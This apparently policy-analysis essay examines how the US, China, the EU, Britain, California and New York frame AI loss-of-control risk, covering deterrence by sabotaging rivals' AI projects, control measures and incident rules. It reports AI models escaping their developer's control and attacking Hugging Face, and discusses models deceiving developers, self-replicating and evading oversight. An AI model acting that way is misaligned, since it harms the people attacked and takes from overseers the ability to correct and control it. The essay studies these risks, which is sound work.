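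In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without any people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. They think a state that ran a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it. If the state kept control, it might gain superintelligence and weapons that cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, for example by revealing where the rival's submarines are.

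An advanced AI project threatens a rival state's survival whether its developers lose control of the AI or keep it, so a government can accept the argument without believing in loss of control. A general in Beijing who dismisses the risk of runaway AI still has to fear an American AI that works perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to disable rivals' projects before they are finished.

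They also think this would be fairly easy, and describe a ladder of increasingly drastic steps:

1. Spies read a developer's internal messages and break into its employees' devices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly degrade the training of a model, or make its chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks hit data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other physical attacks destroy the same targets.
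5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

A state could try to protect its data centres by building them deep underground, but construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

If every government knows all this, none should attempt a recursion, because each can expect a rival to wreck its project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower dared to attack because the other would have destroyed it in return. They believe the United States and China are already in this standoff, but that both have to maintain it. They say each should make clear which projects it would attack, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They compare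 this agreement to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. In calmer times, states could then supervise a slow recursion together.

MAIM applies to both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, warn that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would provoke China to attack it. But a government can easily use only the half of the argument that concerns its rival. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed for general readers, describes MAIM as designed to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict the ambitions of rivals.

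The rest of the plan also suits a competitive government. Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls on chips and model weights to deal with AI agents that somebody deliberately sets loose. They also suggest better forecasting and legal duties for AI systems, which they list under "competitiveness", to address the risk that people hand over more and more decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back. They want compulsory government tests of models at home but reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger one and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped.

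### Would the threat deter anyone?

Critics have mostly attacked the plan as unstable. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well pursue the project.

In the two-state illustration, suppose one state races while the other holds back and tries to sabotage it, succeeding with probability *q*. Successful sabotage puts both states back where they would have been if neither had raced, except that the racer also loses *k*, the extra loss from trying and failing rather than holding back. Racing is then worthwhile if (1 − *q*)(*L* − 8) is greater than *qk*. With *L* = 10 and *k* = 2, sabotage deters the racer if its chance of success is above 50%. With *L* = 20, the chance has to be above 86%. If *k* is zero,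 as Rehman and colleagues in effect suggest, only certain sabotage will deter a state that values the lead at more than 8.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project even if nobody attacked it, leaving less for research. It would also face further escalation, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Each of these raises *k*, so this is a good but limited answer. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat of attack can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. If rivals threaten the riskiest methods most strongly, a developer has a reason to choose safer ones.

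*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offers evidence that sabotage would only cause delay. MIRI is a safety organisation that would rather deterrence prevented advanced AI development altogether. The essay notes that developers can restart training from a saved version, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides carried on at a slower pace. A few exercises are weak evidence, but they fit the Stuxnet figure. To threaten anything worse than delay, a state would have to attack targets unrelated to AI, at a greater risk of war.

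The critics also doubt that states could tell when to attack. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but AI research is automated gradually, so a state can always automate a little more without crossing an obvious line. MIRI adds that full automation is about the last point at which states could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid.

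That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because everyone notices a blackout, while an outsider would struggle to tell when AI had gone from helping with AI development to automating it. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was already helping to build its next generation, which is the gradual approach that MIRI described.

Even good spies might misread what they see. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They sabotage the project, and China retaliates. Officials could also make the opposite mistake, counting chips and missing a better algorithm. DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised senior American officials in this way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race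 to superintelligence has these problems, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, which is true but does not make MAIM stable.

Another problem, which Wildeford and Delaney raise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is that a state can threaten to retaliate against sabotage. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could reasonably prefer some risk of American domination to a nuclear war.

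Even if the threat worked perfectly against China, it would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which came from an American company's own models. Under MAIM, the United States would have to rely on Chinese hackers to stop OpenAI in time to prevent dangers of this kind. The hackers might even make things worse, because someone who secretly corrupts a model's training presumably cannot be sure of only making it less capable, and could make it less obedient too.

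Self-defence can also be part of an argument for restraint. According to the MIRI essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of stopping AI development, called in 2023 for countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Under his proposal, the countries making this threat would first have signed a moratorium on their own frontier AI.

### Getting far enough ahead to be careful

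A second group accepts that the danger may come from American systems, but wants to deal with it after winning a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He called the control of AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem and said that failure could easily be catastrophic.

He thought the danger would be greatest in a close race, because each side would drop its precautions for fear that the other would reach superintelligence first. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," he wrote, since only a "healthy lead" would give democracies the margin of error to get through the period safely.

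Aschenbrenner wanted the same lead for military reasons. He compared it to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He believed that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that China could compete by building more power stations and stealing American algorithms. Readers who cared only about beating China could therefore support the same immediate policy as readers who cared only about loss of control.

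Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes a similar case through two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and American models lead Chinese ones by 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies into releasing models without careful testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It supports safety talks with China, but thinks they would go best if the United States had a large lead.

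Trump's refusals in September suggest that a race does discourage regulation, but also that a large lead may not help.

None of Anthropic's three recommendations would slow an American developer:

- The government should stop chip smuggling and close the loopholes in export controls that Chhabra had described to the Senate.
- It should deter "distillation attacks", in which Chinese companies use thousands of fake accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them.
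- It should promote exports of American AI.

Anthropic also gave reasons to think that Chinese companies would be less careful leaders. Only 3 of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI, the US testing body, used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But the DeepSeek result measures whether a model will help a criminal, which is weak evidence about whether it would escape its developer's control, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were American.

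#### What a lead would buy

A lead is useful for safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. A state that stops for a month while its rival continues at the usual speed loses a month of its lead, and one that works at half speed for a year loses six months. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of safety research. If American companies stopped advancing for that long while Chinese companies continued, they would use up the whole lead that Anthropic hoped to gain.

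So the lead would have to be even larger, or China would have to slow down too. The second possibility explains why Amodei later paired his call for a slowdown with restrictions on chips. But Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 doesn't include a slowdown. The American lead is still growing, and democracies have used their "breathing room" to set rules and norms. Anthropic did not say how large the lead would have to be before some of it could be given up for a slowdown.

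It is hard to see who would decide to give up part of America's lead. A government that had warned voters about China for years would have to announce that China was now far enough behind for America to let it catch up a little. Officials would be more reluctant to do this the more valuable they thought the lead was, and any who thought AI could bring lasting military dominance would have a strong reason to put off the decision for another year.

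*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's story of national survival helps bring about the race it describes. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who studied how governments handled existential threats in the twentieth century. Sears argued that governments failed to remove these threats because a story about protecting the nation won out over one about protecting humanity. If that is right, seeking a lead makes later caution less likely, because the rival sees the effort and speeds up. Aschenbrenner would answer that China will race anyway once it understands what is at stake.

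American policy has not closely matched Aschenbrenner's forecasts either. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a check of those forecasts, Dubach notes that Washington has loosened export controls where Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten security.

#### Has anyone spent a lead on caution?

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a hopeful precedent from the Manhattan Project. Some scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, so the test went ahead.

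Hendrycks and colleagues place this after the defeat of Germany, when the race was over. But Oppenheimer raised the matter with Compton in 1942, when the scientists still feared a German bomb. The story therefore shows that people can be careful during a race, at least when being careful means doing a calculation and the answer is reassuring. It doesn't show anyone giving up a lead over a rival.

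The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It proposed the Baruch Plan but kept building bombs while it negotiated. Under the plan, it would have given up its lead in exchange for an agreement rather than slowing down alone.

Companies provide better examples. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so they could repair their systems first. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in a month than in the whole of 2025. Anthropic could wait partly because no rival was about to release an equivalent. However, it was guarding against misuse by outsiders. It also released a new generation of models in June, so holding back Mythos Preview evidently did not stop development for long.

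The closest case is Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining its next model. The company was arguably ahead of its competitors at the time, though forecasters expected the delay to make very little difference. No government appears to have used a national lead in AI to slow down even this much.

The models by Roussel and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh give some support to the idea that the leader in a race will sometimes pause. But the leader also faces each new danger first. If the United States is two years ahead, it will be the first to run a system that nobody knows how to control, and its lead over China will not make that system safer.

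### Measures that hardly slow anyone down

A government can also choose remedies that barely slow its AI development. The most obvious is research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Rendall and colleagues recommend it for this reason. Whatever a developer believes about the risk of extinction, it benefits from a model that follows instructions.

More capable models make fewer basic mistakes, so companies that compete on quality improve reliability without a special safety effort. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that other properties, such as resistance to deliberate attacks, need separate work. They also acknowledge that safeguards can slow development, because safety research uses computing power that could otherwise speed it up. Rival governments will readily fund this research, but they will resist thorough human review of automated research because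 it would limit machines to the speed of the people checking them. Such review would be one of the strongest protections against a runaway recursion.

Human control of weapons involves a similar choice. AI can sort through battlefield information much faster than officers can, and a commander who has to approve every action may end up approving them without thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues think human approval matters more for severe or escalatory attacks than for every small engagement. They fear a "flash war", in which a minor AI error sets off retaliation before anyone can intervene, much as automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010. A competitive state is likely to require human approval only for the gravest decisions, because that would hinder its army little, while requiring it for every drone might lose a battle.

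Researchers at RAND have presented resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from damage, as a competitive advantage. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) describes the competition as partly a marathon in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. According to RAND's summary, a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it is modestly better at managing risk. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also look for a way to make conflict less likely through resilience without disrupting American progress.

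Resilience is probably the easiest safety argument for persuading a finance ministry, and it works well for failures like the July attack, after which people regained control. It cannot cover what Stix and colleagues call strict loss of control, because by definition nobody recovers from that. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint, which he offers as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Mutual restraint, however, requires rivals to cooperate, which resilience alone does not.

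#### The hotline of 1963

The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow is a good precedent for cooperation that requires little sacrifice from either rival. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two capitals took hours to arrive while both sides prepared for war. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in Geneva to set up a direct communications link. The hotline began as a set of teleprinters connected by a telegraph line through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The two governments first used it in earnest during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967.

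The memorandum was easy to agree on because it did not limit any weapons. Both countries went on adding missiles. Each side only had to believe that a war by misunderstanding would be bad for it. Neither had to trust the other's intentions, verify anything, or accept a weaker position.

The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could do something similar. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might well assume the American government had sent it. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation, and technical details might help China shut the agents out. But Washington can send that message only after it notices the attack, and the message won't stop the agents if their developer can't stop them.

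### The order to wait

A government can sincerely fear loss of control and still threaten its rival's projects, build up a lead, fund alignment research and install a hotline. That fear conflicts with rivalry only when it leads the government to restrain itself.

Guarding against loss of control may sooner or later require an American company to wait while a Chinese company might be catching up. Hendrycks and colleagues want any recursion to proceed slowly and with very little tolerance of risk. Aschenbrenner's margin of error is useful only if somebody uses it, and alignment researchers may find that a model is not safe to develop further. In each case, someone must be able to tell the American company to stop. Warner's bill might have been a first step toward that, but the Senate did not pass it.

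## How the framing differs in China, Europe, Britain and US states

To guard against loss of control, a US government has to tell American companies to wait. Most other governments would be telling foreign companies to wait, which is easier. If governments set priorities by convenience, the framing each one prefers should depend on its position in the race and change when that position does.

### What each position predicts

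A leader should prefer denial, because the relative gain from a ban is large only for a state that controls something its rival needs.

A follower should object to denial, because it bears the loss, but it may welcome restraint on the leader while refusing any for itself. With *L* = 10, a follower that keeps racing is 11 better off if the leader holds back than if both race, because it gets ahead and the danger falls slightly. If both states freeze, the follower stays behind.

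A government with no frontier developers has no lead to gain or lose. If it would also lose 100 in a catastrophe, a slowdown that cut the risk from 10% to 1% would reduce its expected loss by 9, and foreign companies would bear most of the burden. It would lose little by adopting strict rules on loss of control, though companies might respond by keeping their best models out of its market. This prediction is weaker than the other two because having little to lose from a rule doesn't give a government a reason to want it.

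### China's warnings and whom they blame

China is the follower by its own account. Yang Jianlei (2026) admitted in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, a set of essays in a Communist Party journal, that the country still depends on others for high-end training chips and is often in the awkward position of a "chaser".

Chinese leaders have nevertheless talked about losing control of AI more openly than American ones. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores. In July Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for governing AI. In September a Chinese standards committee published version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the possibility of AI systems copying themselves, seeking power and competing with people for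 control. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects the statements by Ding, Li and Xi. MIRI campaigns for an international halt, so it had reason to pick the encouraging parts. Chen Zhimin's People's Daily commentary *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026) quotes another passage from Xi's speech. Right after asking for AI to stay under human control, Xi asked governments to oppose anyone who stretches the concept of national security in AI and puts their own security above that of others. He didn't name the United States or its chip controls, but the reference was clear.

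The July attack on Hugging Face gave Chinese writers someone foreign to blame. Zhong Yan (2026) discussed it in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. Zhong compared OpenAI's models to an exam candidate who breaks out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong called loss of control a real risk, but also quoted the sceptical computer scientist Yann LeCun. Zhong then blamed American policy, arguing that the United States lets the market steer AI and pays too little attention to safety, and cited the attack as proof.

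Under the loss-of-control framing, the developer is to blame, which is awkward for a government whose own companies lead the field. But when the leading developers are American, a Chinese official can use the same framing to criticise a rival. Each state seems to find it easy to talk about whichever danger it can blame on foreigners, so it may be wrong to say that only the misuse framing suits national rivalry.

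However, Zhong proposed only mild measures, calling on leading AI companies around the world to be prudent and fit their models with guardrails, and on developers to set clear limits on what AI agents may decide. Zhong ruled out refusing to develop AI, and criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it hindered innovation.

#### The reaction to Amodei

In September Amodei proposed that American companies slow down. As the country trailing in AI, China had reason to welcome this, but its government attacked his essay within two days. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

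The Global Times complained about "containment provisions", apparently meaning Amodei's wish to keep the chip controls. So the objection was at least partly to denying China chips, as predicted. But the officials and editors could have condemned the chip controls and still welcomed the slowdown. The ministry's word "fearmongering" suggests that it disliked the warning as well as the remedy.

One possible reason is that a follower that learns from the leader gains less when the leader stops. For example, a company that relies on distillation attacks needs new American models to distill. Distrust is a simpler explanation, since a Chinese official could easily suspect that American companies would only pretend to slow down while chip controls continued to slow Chinese companies.

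#### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* printed a much stronger warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals people do not expect and might even threaten human survival.

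*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Its meaning is less certain than the English translation suggests. Some Chinese readers read the phrase more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, and some may see the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

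The warning takes up two clauses of a long article. Qing spends more space on forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks against water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing also complains at length about inequality, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of venture capital in the industry.

Qing does not call for slowing down. The article asks governments to draw red lines and keep AI under human control, but to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. It criticizes "individual countries" for repeated unilateral export controls, which it says have damaged trust and delayed joint work on risk assessment. It proposes that cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, none of which would have much effect on an intelligence explosion.

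Convenience explains most of the remedies Qing proposes. A country trying to catch up would want more sharing, fewer export controls and room for its own companies, whatever it thought of the danger. Convenience explains less well the warning that AI might threaten human survival. Qing could have justified all of these requests by citing only inequality and cybercrime, and giving Party officials this warning also gives them a reason to restrain Chinese companies. Qing also concedes that criminals use open-source tools to produce fake content in bulk, which is awkward when China is trying to spread its own open models around the world.

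So far the warning has had no visible effect on Chinese developers. They already have to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, but officials look mainly for banned political content. Jacquesthibs reports that the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist regards recursive self-improvement as a very plain idea. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies expect AGI but not superintelligence, which would explain why self-improvement frightens them less. In the June essay, which fits this impression, Yang blamed public panic about machines replacing humans on a poor understanding of the technology and described AI as a tool without a will of its own.

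### What the two presidents put in writing

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, but their commitments fell far short of their statements.

#### Beijing, May

The first meeting took place a month after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in the US and China. The two governments agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. Two months later they had announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

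Chow also reports an argument for the talks that a competitive government could accept. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talking showed Americans China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and that they could hardly exploit those vulnerabilities without knowing about them. This argument is a good way to persuade hawks in Washington, but it would presumably make hawks in Beijing less willing to talk.

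#### Washington, September

The next meeting was Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. Earlier that week, in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that this fit poorly with Trump's public statements. On Tuesday Trump had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On Thursday he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same.

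Xi, standing beside him a few hours later, said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg points out that speakers at the UN Security Council had used almost the same words the day before, so the phrase let Xi appear responsible while conceding little. One of Xi's main requests that week was looser chip controls.

The written result had two parts. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the wording from each side:

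- The two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised the next exchange "by November". The Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue and said "in November".
- They agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Neither text limits what anyone may build or mentions chips. Neither defines an incident, so the term could cover a cyberattack by criminals or an escaped swarm of AI agents. That vagueness probably made agreement easier, because each government could accept the channel with the danger that most concerned it in mind.

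The day after Xi left, Trump ruled out closer cooperation, as predicted for a country in the lead. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying that he would "rather not integrate" and that a leading country does not open its technology up to others.

#### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, three days after the *Qiushi* article. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. That would go further than what Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024, which was that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

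But these were remarks, and Voice of America reported that the agreement on military decisions appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, as jacquesthibs notes. So the two governments had committed in writing only to talk and to warn each other. Trump was at least partly right when he said that China shared his position, since neither president had offered to slow his own country's companies.

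Many poorer countries are also followers, and some of them share China's objection to being denied technology. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council in September against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology".

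They had unexpected support from Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. The July attack on his company involved a loss of control, but safeguards against misuse hindered the response. Delangue told the council that his staff tried to use closed American models against the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they defended the company with an open Chinese model.

### The European Union regulates other people's models

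The EU has few developers near the frontier and the strictest rules on loss of control, which fits the third prediction. Its AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A model counts as one of these by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

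The Act leaves most of the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include a model deceiving people, copying itself or resisting changes to its goals.

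A company that follows the Code deals with loss of control in several steps:

1. It writes a safety framework, which defines levels of risk by what a model can do and says which precautions each level requires.
2. It tests each model against these levels and, with some exceptions, has independent evaluators test it too.
3. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If not, it must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk.
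4. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on all this when it releases the model.
5. It watches for serious incidents afterwards and reports them within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The third step is the kind of self-restraint that American politicians refused to impose in September, and it covers development as well as release. The weakness is that the company defines the levels and decides what counts as acceptable. Officials can challenge its reasoning, but a company that sincerely underestimates the danger could follow every step and still go ahead.

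#### What the Commission can enforce

Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market. For models on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

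The Act applies to companies through the models they sell in Europe, so the Commission has much less control over what happens inside an American laboratory. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship at the time, but the other was a stronger model that OpenAI had not released.

#### Who bears the cost

European rules on frontier models cost American companies more than European ones. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, but left the duties on frontier models in place. The high-risk rules would have burdened thousands of European businesses. The choice looks self-interested, though the Commission also had a practical reason to delay, as the technical standards for high-risk uses were not ready.

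The EU also risks retaliation when it regulates foreign companies. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how the Trump administration lobbied against implementing the AI Act and planned tariffs in response to foreign measures that harmed American technology companies. The Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive in 2025, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the Act's rollout. The EU nevertheless kept its rules on frontier models, though dropping them might have helped it avoid a trade dispute. This is some evidence that European officials believe the risks they described are real, or at least that they believe in their right to regulate their own market.

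### Britain changed the name and kept the research

In February 2025, the government renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains why the word matters. "Safety" covers things that may go wrong by themselves, such as aircraft, while "security" implies an attacker. (Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both, so a Chinese ministry could not have made this change.)

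The institute would now prioritise harms with a clear perpetrator, namely biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring the state of the aeroplane.

UK AISI kept studying loss of control, though its name gave people reason to fear it would stop. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself without permission. In July it launched the Alignment Project, which started with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best models' success rate in its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

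Britain still has no law that binds frontier developers. The Labour Party promised one in its 2024 election manifesto, for the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models. The government then kept delaying it, as Kraus notes, but did publish an AI Opportunities Action Plan. UK AISI tests models before release with the companies' permission and cannot stop a release.

The third prediction therefore fails for Britain, or at least needs an extra assumption. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and Britain has no other comparable developer. Britain would have about as little to lose from a strict law as the EU, but British ministers seem to have cared more about American goodwill and investment. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final statement, and it renamed the institute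 the same week. During Trump's state visit that September, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain.

A country can find restraint inconvenient because it depends on the country that would have to be restrained. The simple prediction, based only on whose companies would have to slow down, misses this dependence. British officials have generously supported research on loss of control, which, unlike restraint, annoys nobody.

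### California, where the developers live

California can help show whether national rivalry or hosting the AI industry makes loss of control hard for governments to talk about, because the federal government is subject to both pressures and California mainly to the second. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state has a lot to lose if it drives them away, but it has no army and no China policy. California should find loss of control easier to discuss than the federal government does if rivalry is the obstacle, and harder if hosting the industry is.

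California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The listed causes include a model evading the control of its developer or user.

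The law also regulates what happens inside companies in ways that export controls do not. A company's framework has to cover models it uses only internally, including the risk that one of them gets around human oversight, and the company has to send the state regular summaries of its assessments. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

But a company can comply with SB 53 without slowing down. It must publish and follow a framework, and it largely chooses what the framework contains. The state cannot order it to stop training or to withhold a model, and a violation costs at most $1 million, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on data centres.

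The duty to report incidents is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the July attack on Hugging Face apparently caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether OpenAI's escaped models met these conditions.

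A year earlier, in September 2024, Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have let the state sue them if their models caused great harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models and ignored how and where people used them. He also remarked that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

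California's politicians were able to name loss of control in a law, which Congress had still not done by the end of 2026, though the industry's presence in the state seems to have limited how much the law could require. The contrast with Congress fits the claim that rivalry makes the subject harder to address, but Democrats run California and Republicans ran Washington, so party could also explain the difference.

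#### New York's stronger bill

New York hosts fewer frontier developers than California, so one might expect it to regulate them more strictly, and its legislature first tried to. In June 2025 it passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

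The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
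| Can officials stop a release? | Yes, on the European market | No | No |

The amendments do not fit the prediction well. Hochul had few local developers to protect, but the same companies sell and lobby in New York, and they wanted one set of rules for the whole country. She also had to consider the federal government, whose foreign policy can affect states even though they have none of their own. A week before she signed, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Part of his order of 29 September 2026 also aimed to bring state rules under federal oversight, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

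### France before and after Mistral

These cases fit the predictions about denying technology to others better than the predictions about restraint. China objects to such denial, and Trump refused to share technology because America was ahead, although he also let Nvidia sell the H200. A government with few developers should be able to regulate loss of control, and the EU does, but Britain does not. China has not clearly welcomed restraint on the leading country.

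This sample is too small to settle much, and the governments differ in far more than their positions in the race. The EU also regulates chemicals, food and privacy strictly. The Chinese Communist Party wants any powerful technology to stay under the Party's control as well as humanity's. A British prime minister can usually get a bill through Parliament, while a single objection in the US Senate can block an attempt to fast-track one. Any of these might explain the differences in framing as well as convenience does.

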